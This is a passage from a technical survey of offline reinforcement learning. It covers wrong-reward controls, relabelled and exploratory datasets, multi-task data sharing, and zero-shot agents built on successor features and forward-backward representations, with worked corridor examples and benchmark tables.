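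These agents had information about the task besides the rewards. Li and colleagues changed the environment so that successful episodes ended at the goal with a terminal flag, while failed ones ran until the 500-step limit. A pessimistic method treats the flagged state as one where the agent can safely stay, but has no data on what follows a failed episode. The researchers acknowledge that the original environment, where every episode lasts 500 steps and has no terminal flag, would not usually produce a positive bias.

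Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how episode endings can also affect advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a method that imitates logged actions but gives more weight to those with better outcomes. The weight of an action is

exp((R − V) / β)

where R is the return that followed it, V is the predicted return from that state and β controls how strongly the difference matters. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR becomes plain behaviour cloning.

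With a constant reward of +1, the return is the number of remaining steps. Suppose two logged episodes pass through the same state, one with 10 steps left and the other with 20. With V = 15 and β = 5, their weights are about 0.37 and 2.72, so AWR weights the longer episode more than seven times as heavily. A constant reward of −1 would favour the shorter one by the same factor. A constant can therefore be a useful reward if the length of an episode depends on how well the agent does.

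### Estimating the bias

Li and colleagues suggest running the wrong-reward control on benchmark logs and using the results to estimate their positive data bias as

J* / (J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated))

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If J* is 100 and the worst of the three scores is 60, the estimate is 100/40 = 2.5. If the worst score reaches J* or more, the estimate is infinite.

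With J* set to 100, ATAC's scores give estimates of about 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for the mixed half-cheetah log. The estimate also depends on the method. CQL scored 36.9 on hopper-medium with random rewards, which gives only 1.6. Adding a constant to every return changes the estimate too. With 100 more points on each, the first example would give 200/40 = 5, although the gap between the policies is the same. It is therefore better to report the individual scores as well.

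### Finding tasks where the reward matters

Shin and colleagues needed logs on which better rewards would lead to better policies. As *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* had already reported, many D4RL logs fail this requirement. The researchers tested AWR and three other methods with every reward set to zero or to the dataset's average, and published the results for AWR. They then calculated how much performance was lost:

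(true-reward score − best uninformative score) / (true-reward score − worst uninformative score)

The uninformative scores apparently include a random policy's score. The researchers kept tasks with a loss of about 20 per cent or more. On a medium-sized maze where the logged agent had travelled between random locations, AWR scored 134.6 with the true reward, 30.5 with the average reward and 34.5 with zero reward, a loss of 86 per cent. They also kept a smaller maze, a traffic-merging task, the random half-cheetah log and one kitchen task.

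On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR lost only 4.6 per cent without the reward, whereas ATAC lost about a third of its score with random rewards. AWR's return of 4,138.2 with the true reward is a D4RL score of about 36, almost the same as the 35.9 that behaviour cloning achieved in the other study. ATAC scored 47.4 with the true reward. AWR therefore seems to have lost little without the reward because it had gained little from it. A small loss can mean that the method makes poor use of the reward, rather than that the data are good enough without one.

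Shin and colleagues also designed new tasks in which the reward was learned from human or simulated judgements about which of two logged clips was better. In one, an agent learned to circle a maze anticlockwise. The log contained only journeys between random points, none of them a complete circuit, so the agent clearly had to stitch parts of different journeys together.

Another task used CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. The log contained 1,000 episodes of random actions, each 200 steps long. After relabelling, one agent learned to balance the pole and kept it up for an average of 111 steps, compared with 23 in the log. Two others learned to spin it, one clockwise for 128 steps and the other anticlockwise for 190. The pole can't spin both ways at once, so a single policy's clockwise and anticlockwise steps can total at most 200. These two counts total 318, which shows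 that the rewards made a difference, even without a wrong-reward control.

Researchers still use D4RL to test learned rewards. *SR-Reward* (2025), for example, replaces the logged rewards with learned ones and compares the resulting policies with behaviour cloning. Every 10,000 training steps, it runs the policy for 25 test episodes, and it keeps the version with the highest average return. Over a million steps, this means using the true reward to choose the best of about 100 versions. For a fair comparison, a zero-reward agent's best version would need to be chosen the same way.

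### Changing the data instead of the reward

The survival instinct can also help with safety. If a log contains only safe states and an agent can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent should avoid danger without an explicit safety rule. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots earn rewards for a task and incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the ordinary task reward.

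ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, counting one where its cost equalled the limit to two decimal places. PSPI did so on 6, and the best specialised safety method for each dataset did so on 7. The specialised methods had access to all the data and knew the cost limit. However, ATAC often earned less reward, and both ATAC and PSPI exceeded twice the cost limit on all four tasks that involve moving in a circle.

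The researchers suspect that the circle datasets are simply difficult, since other methods also struggled with them. Alternatively, deleting the unsafe transitions may have left gaps in the safe routes, so the agent could not complete the task without leaving the data. The results are preliminary, with only three seeds per dataset.

### What this means for relabelled tasks

Changing the task should remove most of the advantage of good data, though less of it for the ant that must turn by 30 degrees than for the jumping cheetah. *MOPO* and *COMBO* do not report a wrong-reward control for either task. The most informative control might be to train on the old reward and score with the new one, which would show how much of the new task the old behaviour already solves.

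The survival instinct remains after relabelling, but it can then hurt the agent's performance. In the corridor where every logged run moves right, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will score −3 whether its reward labels are correct, zero, random or negated. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling cannot easily correct a bias in the data, and that even the correct reward may not lead to the correct behaviour.

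Their guarantee of good performance does not help here either. It assumes that the data cover the optimal policy, or more precisely that the ratio

d*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

has a finite upper limit, where d* is how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and μ is the pair's probability in the data. In the corridor, the optimal policy goes left from cell 4, which never happens in the log, so the ratio is infinite. The constrained problem still has a solution, but its return is −3 and the optimum is +3. The gap ε is therefore 6, and a guarantee of coming within 6 points of the optimum is no better than what copying the log already achieves. Any relabelled task that requires extrapolation violates this assumption by design.

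In practice, pessimism is usually less absolute than this, as MOPO's finite penalty illustrates.

If an agent does badly on a relabelled task, comparing it with one trained on zero rewards can help explain why. If both behave the same way, the new reward has little effect, either because the method makes poor use of it or because pessimism is too strong. Retraining with less pessimism could help show which.

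Opposite rewards, as in CartPole, would also be a useful check. Researchers could relabel the ant's log once for running 90 degrees to the left and once for 90 degrees to the right. A policy that ignored the labels would lose as much speed reward on one task as it gained on the other, so only a method that used the new rewards could do well on both.

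## What changes when the data were collected for no task?

A log of running contains little jumping because the policy that produced it was not rewarded for jumping. One remedy is to collect the data before choosing a task. An agent explores without a task reward, and researchers then relabel its log separately for each task they want to test.

Suppose the exploring agent in the corridor goes left or right at random. In a hundred runs of three moves, about a dozen go left on every move and about a dozen go right on every move. The log therefore contains every step needed for a return of +3, whether the new reward favours left or right. Q-learning can solve both tasks from this log, while behaviour cloning copies the random walk and averages 0 on both.

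In a much longer corridor, though, a thousand random runs of 20 moves will typically get no further than about 14 cells to the left of the start. A task that rewards 20 steps to the left would still require extrapolation towards the end. Many exploring agents therefore use an intrinsic reward, which they compute themselves to favour unfamiliar or varied behaviour.

### Plain value learning on exploratory data

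*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) compares nine ways of exploring. One takes random actions. Three (ICM, Disagreement and RND) seek out states that a learned model predicts badly, two (APT and ProtoRL) try to cover as many states as possible, and three (DIAYN, SMM and APS) learn a varied set of skills.

The researchers call their design ExORL, and others have since used its logs to train zero-shot agents. In the standard version, each explorer collects a million transitions, or 1,000 episodes. The 12 relabelled tasks cover five simulated environments. A walking robot has to stand, walk, run or flip, a cheetah has to run forwards or backwards, and a point in a maze has to reach one of the four corners. The other two tasks are reaching with a robot arm and swinging up a pole on a cart.

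They then trained policies with behaviour cloning, CQL, TD3+BC, CRR and TD3. CRR imitates only the logged actions with favourable value estimates. TD3 is a standard algorithm for agents that can collect new data. It uses the lower of two value estimates to limit overestimation, but does nothing to keep the policy close to the logged data.

TD3 usually beat CQL, CRR and TD3+BC on the exploratory data, though the paper gives each method's scores only in charts. Trained on a single log collected without any reward, the walking robot almost mastered standing and walking but did less well at running. On the pole and robot-arm tasks, offline learning matched or exceeded online learning, but on the cheetah's running task it was still well below the best possible performance. Yarats and colleagues think the exploring agents had not reached enough high-reward states.

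Seeking out new states can also make the data worse. On the robot-arm task, random actions produced better data than any of the other explorers, which moved the arm to useless positions outside its workspace. Random actions kept the hand closer to where it started.

To compare task-specific data with data collected for no task, the researchers trained TD3 online to make the walking robot stand and kept its replay buffer. They relabelled the rewards in this buffer and in a ProtoRL log for standing, walking, running and flipping, then trained TD3 offline on each. Average performance was 106 per cent higher with the ProtoRL log than with the replay buffer.

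A partly exploratory log can also help. In a separate test, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data while keeping the total at a million transitions. When a quarter of the data came from exploration, TD3 did almost as well on the new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone. TD3+BC and behaviour cloning did not benefit in the same way.

Part of TD3's lead over the other methods may come from tuning. Yarats and colleagues chose the settings for the offline methods on a log from a cheetah trained to run, the kind of data those methods were designed for. For TD3+BC, they tried values up to 50 for the setting that weakens imitation as it increases, and chose 2.5. A higher value might have worked better on exploratory data. Tuning is a less convincing explanation for CQL, because they chose a pessimism strength of 0.01, the lowest of the seven values they tried.

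ExORL also did not test any method that learns a dynamics model. TD3 transferred poorly from the standing log relabelled for flipping, a test much like the jumping cheetah, but this does not show that model-based methods such as MOPO or COMBO would have failed too.

### Does clever exploration beat random actions?

In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) used a similar design with 14 tasks and up to five million transitions per log. They compared random actions with six curiosity-driven explorers, including their own, which plans ahead with a learned model to find unfamiliar states. They tested only one offline method, CRR. The table gives its scores on five tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. For the last column, an agent that had been given the task collected the data.

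| Task | Random actions | Best curious explorer | Agent that knew the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 943 | 975 | 984 |
| The same, with restricted starting states | 0 | 963 | 974 |
| Turn an object with a finger (hard) | 544 | 975 | 977 |
| Walker: stand | 298 | 535 | 992 |
| Walker: walk | 147 | 446 | 978 |

(Another table in the paper gives 627 for the best explorer on the standing task.)

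The third column makes curiosity look better than it is, because the best explorer differs from task to task. Across all 14 tasks, random actions average 494, while the six curious explorers average between 364 and 624. The researchers' own explorer has the highest average, but this is far below the 935 for data from an agent that knew the task. Random actions can be surprisingly good, though the ball task suggests that this may depend heavily on a convenient starting position.

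The results for the walking robot are puzzling because Yarats and colleagues almost solved standing and walking with a fifth as much data. The offline method, CRR, may be partly responsible, since TD3 outperformed it on ExORL. Lambert and colleagues say that further work is needed to separate the effects of CRR's limits from those of the data's quality.

They also found that a log's size predicted performance much better than its rewards did. However, their logs ranged from 2,000 to five million transitions, a range so wide that size was almost bound to matter. The finding does not show that size would matter more than content among logs of similar size.

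Task-specific data sometimes transferred badly even to a slightly different goal. Exploratory data could do better on such goals in two environments, but its advantage was less clear in three others, including the cheetah and the walking robot.

### Choosing one log out of ten

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Data Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the ant and the jumping cheetah and used MOPO as the offline method. For the ant, they trained ten policies together and rewarded each one for its distance from the most similar of the others. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. After training, each policy filled a separate buffer.

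Once the researchers know the task, they relabel all ten buffers, calculate the batch mean of each and train MOPO on the buffer with the highest mean. This requires no trials in the simulator.

They justify the method with a bound on how far MOPO's return can fall below the optimum. The bound grows with the Wasserstein distance between the logged state-action pairs and those of an optimal policy. Ten widely spaced policies make it more likely that one of them is close to what the new task requires. But the proof assumes a dynamics model that returns the next state of the most similar stored transition. In the corridor where every logged run goes right, such a model would predict that a push to the left moves the agent right. The theory therefore explains why nearby data help, but not how a neural network might extrapolate.

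The researchers tested MOPO on six directions for the ant. They also tried mixing the two buffers with the highest batch means and mixing all ten.

| Direction | Best buffer | Best two mixed | All ten mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1,236.3 | 1,437.2 | 989.1 |
| 60° | 910.7 | 1,285.3 | 593.9 |
| 120° | 1,362.5 | 917.1 | 281.9 |
| 180° | 829.7 | 1,034.4 | 717.7 |
| 240° | 1,416.8 | 1,373.7 | 850.8 |
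| 300° | 1,141.7 | 1,087.3 | 817.8 |

Mixing all ten buffers gave the worst result in every direction. If the buffers are the same size, only a tenth of MOPO's simulated runs start in the most useful one. He and colleagues describe the mixture of two buffers as better than the single best buffer, but it was better in only three of the six directions, and its average lead was about 3 per cent.

We can learn little about extrapolation from these scores. According to the researchers, the ten policies spread out evenly in all directions. If the spacing were exactly even, neighbouring policies would be 36 degrees apart and no target direction could be more than 18 degrees from the nearest policy. An ant that copied the nearest policy would keep at least 95 per cent of its speed reward.

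With data from a policy trained only to run at 0 degrees, MOPO did badly in directions far from 0 degrees. He and colleagues also trained policies on a combination of the 0-degree reward and the diversity reward. One of them veered off by about 30 degrees, and MOPO then did well at 60 degrees. That target was about 30 degrees from the nearest data, the same gap MOPO had managed in the original ant test.

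For the cheetah, the researchers trained five policies on the running reward alone and five on that reward plus a diversity reward. With rewards relabelled for jumping, MOPO's return was 1,153.0 on data from the first five policies and 1,721.3 on data from the second five. For crawling, where the reward favours a low body, the returns were 1,239.0 and 1,348.2, but the second figure has a standard deviation of 274, so the difference may be due to chance.

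Both jumping returns are far below the 4,016.6 that MOPO achieved on the original jumping task. The original log covered a policy's full training, whereas these buffers contain only the behaviour of finished policies. That could explain the gap, although other details of the tasks may also differ.

Both experiments still depend partly on a task. The cheetah policies all received the running reward, and the ant's diversity reward measured only its position on the ground. He et al. acknowledge that measuring only position requires knowing in advance how the task reward will be computed.

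Choosing a buffer by its batch mean can also lead to the wrong choice. In the corridor, suppose every run in one buffer goes from cell 4 to 3, back to 4 and to 3 again. Under the reward for going left, this buffer has a mean return of +1, and no path made of its steps does better. Another buffer contains the three runs from the earlier stitching example. Its mean return is −1, so we would choose the first buffer, even though the best path stitched from the second has a return of +3.

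### What broad data test

When the data are broad, the log is more likely to contain the behaviour a new task needs, at least in pieces. Yarats and colleagues suspect that TD3 does well on ExORL because the data allow more stitching and require less severe extrapolation.

This fits how overestimation arises, since a log that contains nearly every action leaves few whose values the network must estimate without data. A penalty on actions missing from the log therefore has little to correct. A term that favours imitation can make the policy worse, because it trains the policy to copy aimless exploration.

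A high score on exploratory data mainly shows that a method can find useful steps and join them. It is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the same score on a narrow log. Researchers could make the test harder by deleting part of the log. For the ant, they could remove every transition in which it moves within 20 degrees of the target direction, then within 40 and 60 degrees, and see when each method fails.

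Broad data also make agents more sensitive to bad rewards. In the wrong-reward controls by Li and colleagues, negated rewards harmed PSPI far more on the hopper's varied medium-replay log than on its expert log. The corridor shows why, since with the random log even a pessimistic agent can go either way, so reversing the reward changes its true return from +3 to −3.

An exploratory log usually lacks the positive data bias that can hide a faulty reward. This makes it a good test of whether a method uses its reward, but mistakes in the reward also matter more. For instance, the cheetah's height reward can favour dangerous postures as well as jumps, and an exploring cheetah has probably tried more of those postures than one learning to run.

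### When data from other tasks help

Many real logs were collected for several tasks, rather than for one or none. A robot's owner may have some data for each task, and can enlarge the log for one by relabelling the data from the others.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated two-legged walker that had to run forwards, run backwards or jump. They trained CQL on each task's own data, and then on that data plus all the relabelled data from the other two tasks. The table shows the average returns for three combinations of logs.

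| Combination | Task and type of log | Own transitions | Own data only | All data shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forwards, medium-replay | 109,900 | 998.9 | 966.2 |
| 1 | Backwards, medium-replay | 109,980 | 1,298.6 | 1,147.5 |
| 1 | Jump, medium-replay | 109,511 | 1,603.1 | 1,224.7 |
| 2 | Forwards, medium | 27,646 | 297.4 | 848.7 |
| 2 | Backwards, medium | 31,298 | 207.5 | 600.4 |
| 2 | Jump, medium | 100,000 | 351.1 | 776.1 |
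| 3 | Forwards, medium-replay | 109,900 | 590.1 | 701.4 |
| 3 | Backwards, medium | 31,298 | 614.7 | 756.7 |
| 3 | Jump, expert | 5,000 | 1,575.2 | 885.1 |

Sharing data helped on five of the nine tasks. Every task with a return below 620 on its own data improved, and every task with a return above 990 got worse. The expert jumper's return fell the most. The researchers had added more than 28 times as much running data to its 5,000 transitions of excellent jumping.

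Yu and colleagues blame the way pessimistic methods stay close to the data. They describe such methods as maximising

J_D(π) − αD(π, π_β)

where J_D(π) is the policy's return as estimated from the log, D measures how far the policy is from the behaviour policy π_β, and α sets how much that distance matters. Adding data changes π_β. Suppose the expert jumper always takes a certain action in some state, while the running data never contain it there. If each log visits the state in proportion to its size, the action's share of the data falls from 100 per cent to about 3 per cent. The penalty then pushes the policy away from the expert's behaviour.

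The measured distances support this only in part. For the expert jumper, the average divergence between the policy and the data rose from 3.1 to 27.5. But it also rose for the medium jumper, from 5.6 to 21.3, even though that agent's return more than doubled. An agent with poor data of its own also has less to lose from the change and more to gain from new transitions.

Their remedy, conservative data sharing (CDS), shares only some of the relabelled transitions. It uses a pessimistic value function to estimate each transition's value for the target task, and shares those with estimates above the average for the target task's own data. If that average is 40, CDS adds a running transition estimated at 55 to the jumping log but leaves out one estimated at 25. Across several sets of robot and navigation tasks, CDS beat the next best method by 17.5 per cent on average.

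Pessimism also lowers the estimates for unfamiliar transitions, so CDS may reject some of the data from which the agent would have learned something new.

### Labelling other data with zero

When nobody can compute the new reward for the added data, a crude substitute may be enough. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests unlabelled data sharing (UDS), which gives every added transition a reward of zero, the lowest possible in the paper's setting. The paper found that UDS could outperform methods that learn a reward function.

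An added transition can be useful even with the wrong reward because it shows where an action leads. If an agent earns a reward only for reaching cell 1, the correct reward for the steps from cell 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2 is zero, but Q-learning can still pass the value of the final step back through them.

In other tasks, zero is wrong, but the error may be harmless. Let f be the fraction of a state-action pair's occurrences that have the true reward r. The average label for that pair is then

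f × r + (1 − f) × 0 = fr

If f is 0.1 for every pair, all the rewards shrink to a tenth of their size and the best policy stays the same. If f varies, the best policy can change. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.5 and always carries the correct label, while another has a true reward of 1 but carries the correct label only a quarter of the time. Their average labels are 0.5 and 0.25, so the agent will prefer the worse action.

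Yu and colleagues derive a bound that accounts for both this bias and the benefit of more data. The error due to limited data can grow with the square of the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), whereas the error due to wrong rewards grows only in proportion to H. Zero labels are therefore more attractive for long tasks, provided there are enough additional data. To reduce the error due to limited data by a factor of H, the combined log needs on the order of H² times as many transitions in the relevant states as the labelled log, or about 10,000 times as many with a discount factor of 0.99.

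The researchers also expect UDS to work well when a few good demonstrations are labelled and a large amount of mediocre data is not. It is less likely to help when there isn't much more unlabelled data than labelled data, because the bias can then outweigh the benefit. Giving more weight to the transitions CDS would favour reduces the bias, even though they are still labelled with zero reward.

UDS could not replace relabelling in a test like the jumping cheetah. None of the running data are labelled for jumping, so every reward would be zero and the log would contain no information about the new task. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 theoretical paper, instead estimates the reward from labelled data and uses that estimate to relabel the rest. This method also needs some labelled examples.

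Recent theoretical work covers what tasks can share besides transitions. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) shows that a representation learned from several tasks' logs can reduce the data needed for a new task with the same underlying structure. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reward-free learning to guide data collection for many tasks whose rewards are combinations of a few basic ones. The ant tasks' rewards have this form. Apart from the control cost, the reward for any direction is a combination of v_x and v_y, so an agent that knew the rewards for running at 0 and 90 degrees could work out the reward for every other direction.

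## Can one agent serve any new reward without retraining?

The tests described so far train a new policy for each new reward. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first trains on transitions without rewards. After this training, researchers choose a reward function and label a sample of states with it. The agent uses these labelled states only to identify the task, and must produce a policy without further training.

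*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) describes successor features and forward-backward representations as two leading ways to build an agent that can serve new rewards without retraining. Both learn in advance where different policies lead, so only a short calculation is needed when a new reward arrives.

### Successor features

A feature is a number computed from the state, such as a robot's speed or the height of its body. Let φ(s) be a vector of such features, and suppose that the reward for entering state s is a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·w. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals. These totals are the successor features:

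ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

Here the agent starts in s, takes action a, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and follows a given policy throughout. The value of the action is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

An agent can learn ψ from a log much as Q-learning learns values, using the target φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′), which contains no reward.

But ψ depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on w. The training program therefore draws many random vectors z, treats each as the weights of an imaginary task, and trains one network to act well for any z it receives. When the real reward arrives, least-squares regression of the labels on the features gives its weights:

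w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

The agent then follows the policy it learned for z = w. If training has succeeded, this gives an optimal policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

### Two features in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the seven-cell corridor has only two features. The first is always 1, and the second is the position x, which runs from −3 in cell 1 to 3 in cell 7. As before, the agent makes three moves from cell 4 without discounting, but now it collects the reward of each cell it enters. If it goes all the way left, it enters positions −1, −2 and −3, so its successor features are (3, −6). Going all the way right gives (3, 6).

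The table shows three new rewards, with the weights fitted to one labelled sample from each cell.

| Reward | Fitted weights | Predicted return, all left | Predicted return, all right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x | (0, −1) | 6 | −6 | Goes left, correctly |
| 1 for entering cell 3, otherwise 0 | (1/7, −1/28) | 0.64 | 0.21 | Goes left, past cell 3 |
| 1 for entering cell 1 or 7, otherwise 0 | (2/7, 0) | 0.86 | 0.86 | Has no preference |

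The features express the first reward exactly. The best fit to the second rises slightly towards the left, so the agent walks through cell 3 and on to cell 1. It earns 1, although stepping back and forth would have earned 2. The third reward is symmetrical, so the fitted slope is zero and every policy looks equally good.

The problem here lies in the features, so more pessimism or a better log would not help. Adding x² as a third feature would make the agent head for the ends, and one feature per cell could express any reward for entering a cell. A robot has far too many states to give each one its own feature. Some rewards, like the jumping cheetah's, also include a control cost, which features of the state alone generally can't capture because it depends on the action.

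### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations don't require features chosen in advance. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ after taking action a in s. With M, the value of any reward is a sum over future states:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

A table of M would be impossibly large for a robot, so the method approximates it with two learned vectors:

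M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward vector F summarises where the policy for task z goes next, the backward vector B summarises s′ as a destination, and ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the data. Substituting this into the sum gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z, where z = E[r(s)B(s)]

To identify a new task, the agent multiplies the backward vector of each labelled state by that state's reward and averages the results.

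The agent is still limited in which rewards it can represent. Suppose training in the corridor produced B(s) = (1, x), and the new reward is 1 for entering cell 1. With all seven cells equally common, z is (1/7, −3/7). The agent then in effect pursues the reward B(s)·E[BBᵀ]⁻¹z = 1/7 − 3x/28, which is the same line that a least-squares fit with the two features above gives. In practice B has many more dimensions, which are trained to predict where policies go, but the agent still cannot represent a reward outside their span.

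### Which tasks should the agent practise?

Touati and Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations in 2021. The following year, with Rapin, they asked the larger question in a paper titled *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* Current work still builds on that paper. Bendib and colleagues, for example, took two of their feature-learning methods from it and followed its procedure of revealing the rewards of 5,120 random states.

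Their own work concerns the imaginary tasks used in training. The standard approach draws z uniformly from all directions in the feature space. But a robot's body limits how its behaviour can vary, so in a space of 50 features most directions make little difference to which policy is best. They prove that the variance in return between policies, averaged over uniformly drawn tasks, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

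where d is the number of features and the λs are the variances of the policies' feature totals along their principal directions. Suppose policies differ along only two directions, with a variance of 10 in each. With 50 features the average is 20/50 = 0.4, and with 1,000 features it is 0.02. A task aligned with one of the two directions would have a variance of 10. When nearly all policies earn the same return, noise in training can easily hide which one is better.

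Bendib and colleagues therefore derive the practice tasks from the log. They take a random stretch of a trajectory, add up its discounted features and scale the resulting vector to length 1. Of all task vectors of that length, this one gives the stretch its highest score. They repeat this 10,000 times, fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors and draw the practice tasks from it.

They tested seven ways of learning features on a cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, with four tasks for each robot. The data were ExORL logs of 10 million transitions from RND, an explorer that seeks out unfamiliar states. They report an average gain of 20 per cent, with better results in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar ones in the other two. (Seven methods on three robots should make 21 comparisons, so the count seems to leave some out.) A separate comparison shows how much the source of the practice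 tasks matters:

| Source of practice tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole logged trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to those stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

The full method gains 25, 9 and 11 per cent here, about 15 on average. The gain for the four-legged robot is uncertain because the uniform score has a standard deviation of 124. Using the stretches directly achieves a little under half of the total improvement. Whole trajectories work badly because they mix several behaviours, and for a robot that struggles to get up again, they mostly show what happens after a fall.

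The new method's advantage grows with the number of features. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on uniformly drawn tasks failed almost completely on the cheetah and the walker, while the new method's performance stayed fairly stable. The new method therefore makes it easier to add features to express more rewards.

Zero-shot tests on such data are stricter than the jumping cheetah test because the agent doesn't know the reward during training, but easier because it has much broader data. Logs this varied probably already contain the behaviour and states needed to earn the new reward.

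Drawing practice tasks from the log should also help most when the new reward favours behaviour already in the log. If the log contained only running, few practice tasks would resemble jumping. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrepresent behaviours that are possible but rare in the data.

### When the agent sees only images

The agents in those experiments received exact measurements of the robot's body. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that performance drops sharply when agents receive images instead. They tested forward-backward representations and HILP, a method based on successor features, on ExORL data.

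To find the cause, they compared versions of HILP on the walker's standing task. With either kind of input, the agent's reward estimates rose with the trajectories' true returns. But with images, its value estimates followed the returns much less closely. The fitted reward was therefore reasonable, and the main weakness was in predicting future features.

Errors in those predictions can have large effects. Sun and colleagues bound the error in the agent's values, measured against the optimal ones, by

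3‖z‖ / (1 − γ) × the largest error in the successor features

With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 300 times the size of z. This is a worst case, so actual losses may be far smaller.

To address this, they train the image-processing network separately to predict the next state and infer which action the robot took, with extra weight on the pixels that most affect the value estimate. They also use a more flexible policy network, and report the best zero-shot results so far on 16 image-based tasks. As in the previous tests, the reward is new, but the camera images show the same kinds of movement as the training data.

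### Goals as a family of rewards

Goal-reaching tasks have an especially simple reward. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) uses −1 for every step before the agent reaches the goal and 0 once it gets there, so the fastest route has the highest return. With a discount factor of 0.9, arriving after three steps gives a return of −2.71 and arriving after five gives −4.10. Each possible goal defines one reward in the family, and researchers can relabel a log for any of them.

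A goal is also easier to communicate than most rewards, because the researchers can give the agent the goal state. Random labelled samples can fail to convey the goal. If one logged state in 10,000 counts as the goal, 5,120 random samples will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, in which case every label will be the same.

With forward-backward representations, the agent can compute the task vector z directly from the goal state g. If episodes don't end at the goal, adding 1 to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and makes the reward 1 at g and 0 elsewhere. The formula for z then gives ρ(g)B(g). The length of z doesn't affect which policy is best, so the agent can drop the factor ρ(g) and use B(g). If B doesn't separate the goal from its surroundings, the agent may still overshoot, as it did with cell 3.

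A new goal, like any new reward, can require actions that the log lacks. Wibault and colleagues measure this with κ. They compare how often the optimal policy takes an action in a given state on the way to a goal with how often a policy that imitates the log does so, and κ is the largest ratio of the first to the second. Their error bound grows with κ, which is infinite if the imitating policy never takes a necessary action.

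Their remedy is to learn movements relative to the agent's surroundings, such as going to the corner directly ahead instead of to one particular corner. A high-level policy chooses these movements and a low-level policy carries them out. Suppose a maze has ten similar corners and the log shows a left turn at nine of them. If each corner is treated separately, κ is infinite because the log has no left turn at the tenth, but the nine recorded turns cover all ten corners if they are treated as one situation. Wibault and colleagues report better results on high-dimensional tasks than with methods tied to absolute positions.

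In these tests, the goal's reward is new, and the agent may also have to act in a new place. Whether that place counts as a new state depends on which differences the agent can safely ignore. For example, an agent that has learned from nine corners would be wrong to treat a tenth like the others if the tenth has a hole in the floor.

### OGBench and its five goals

OGBench is a benchmark for reaching goals from offline data, with tasks that include navigating mazes, moving cubes and solving puzzles. For methods that expect an ordinary reward, it also offers five single-task versions of each environment, which use the same recorded movements but label them with rewards for different goals. These versions are relabelled tasks, but they don't test zero-shot generalisation when researchers train a separate policy for each goal.

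*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) evaluated methods on 100 of these tasks. The paper's method, UHM, learns a model that directly predicts where a policy will be after any chosen number of steps. It can predict far ahead without feeding each prediction into the next. MOPO's rollouts do this, so their errors build up. The table gives success rates in per cent for UHM and four methods with closely matched designs.

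| Method | How it looks ahead | 50 standard tasks | 25 noisy tasks | 25 long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC, retuned | One logged step | 35 | 23 | 5 |
| MBTD(λ) | Model, one step at a time | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| DTD(λ) | Several logged steps | 52 | 23 | 13 |
| GHM | Model, direct jump of unspecified length | 48 | 38 | 16 |
| UHM | Model, direct jump of chosen length | 55 | 39 | 22 |

Across all 100 tasks, UHM averages about 43 per cent and GHM about 38, a relative lead of 14 per cent.

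A learned model does not guarantee success on these tasks. MOPO, which did well on the jumping cheetah, succeeds only 4 per cent of the time on the standard set. Chung and colleagues suggest that its uncertainty penalty interferes with learning when rewards are rare. On the largest humanoid maze, DTD(λ) reaches 46 per cent without a model, compared with 10 per cent for UHM. Chung and colleagues think a body with so many moving parts is still hard to model accurately.

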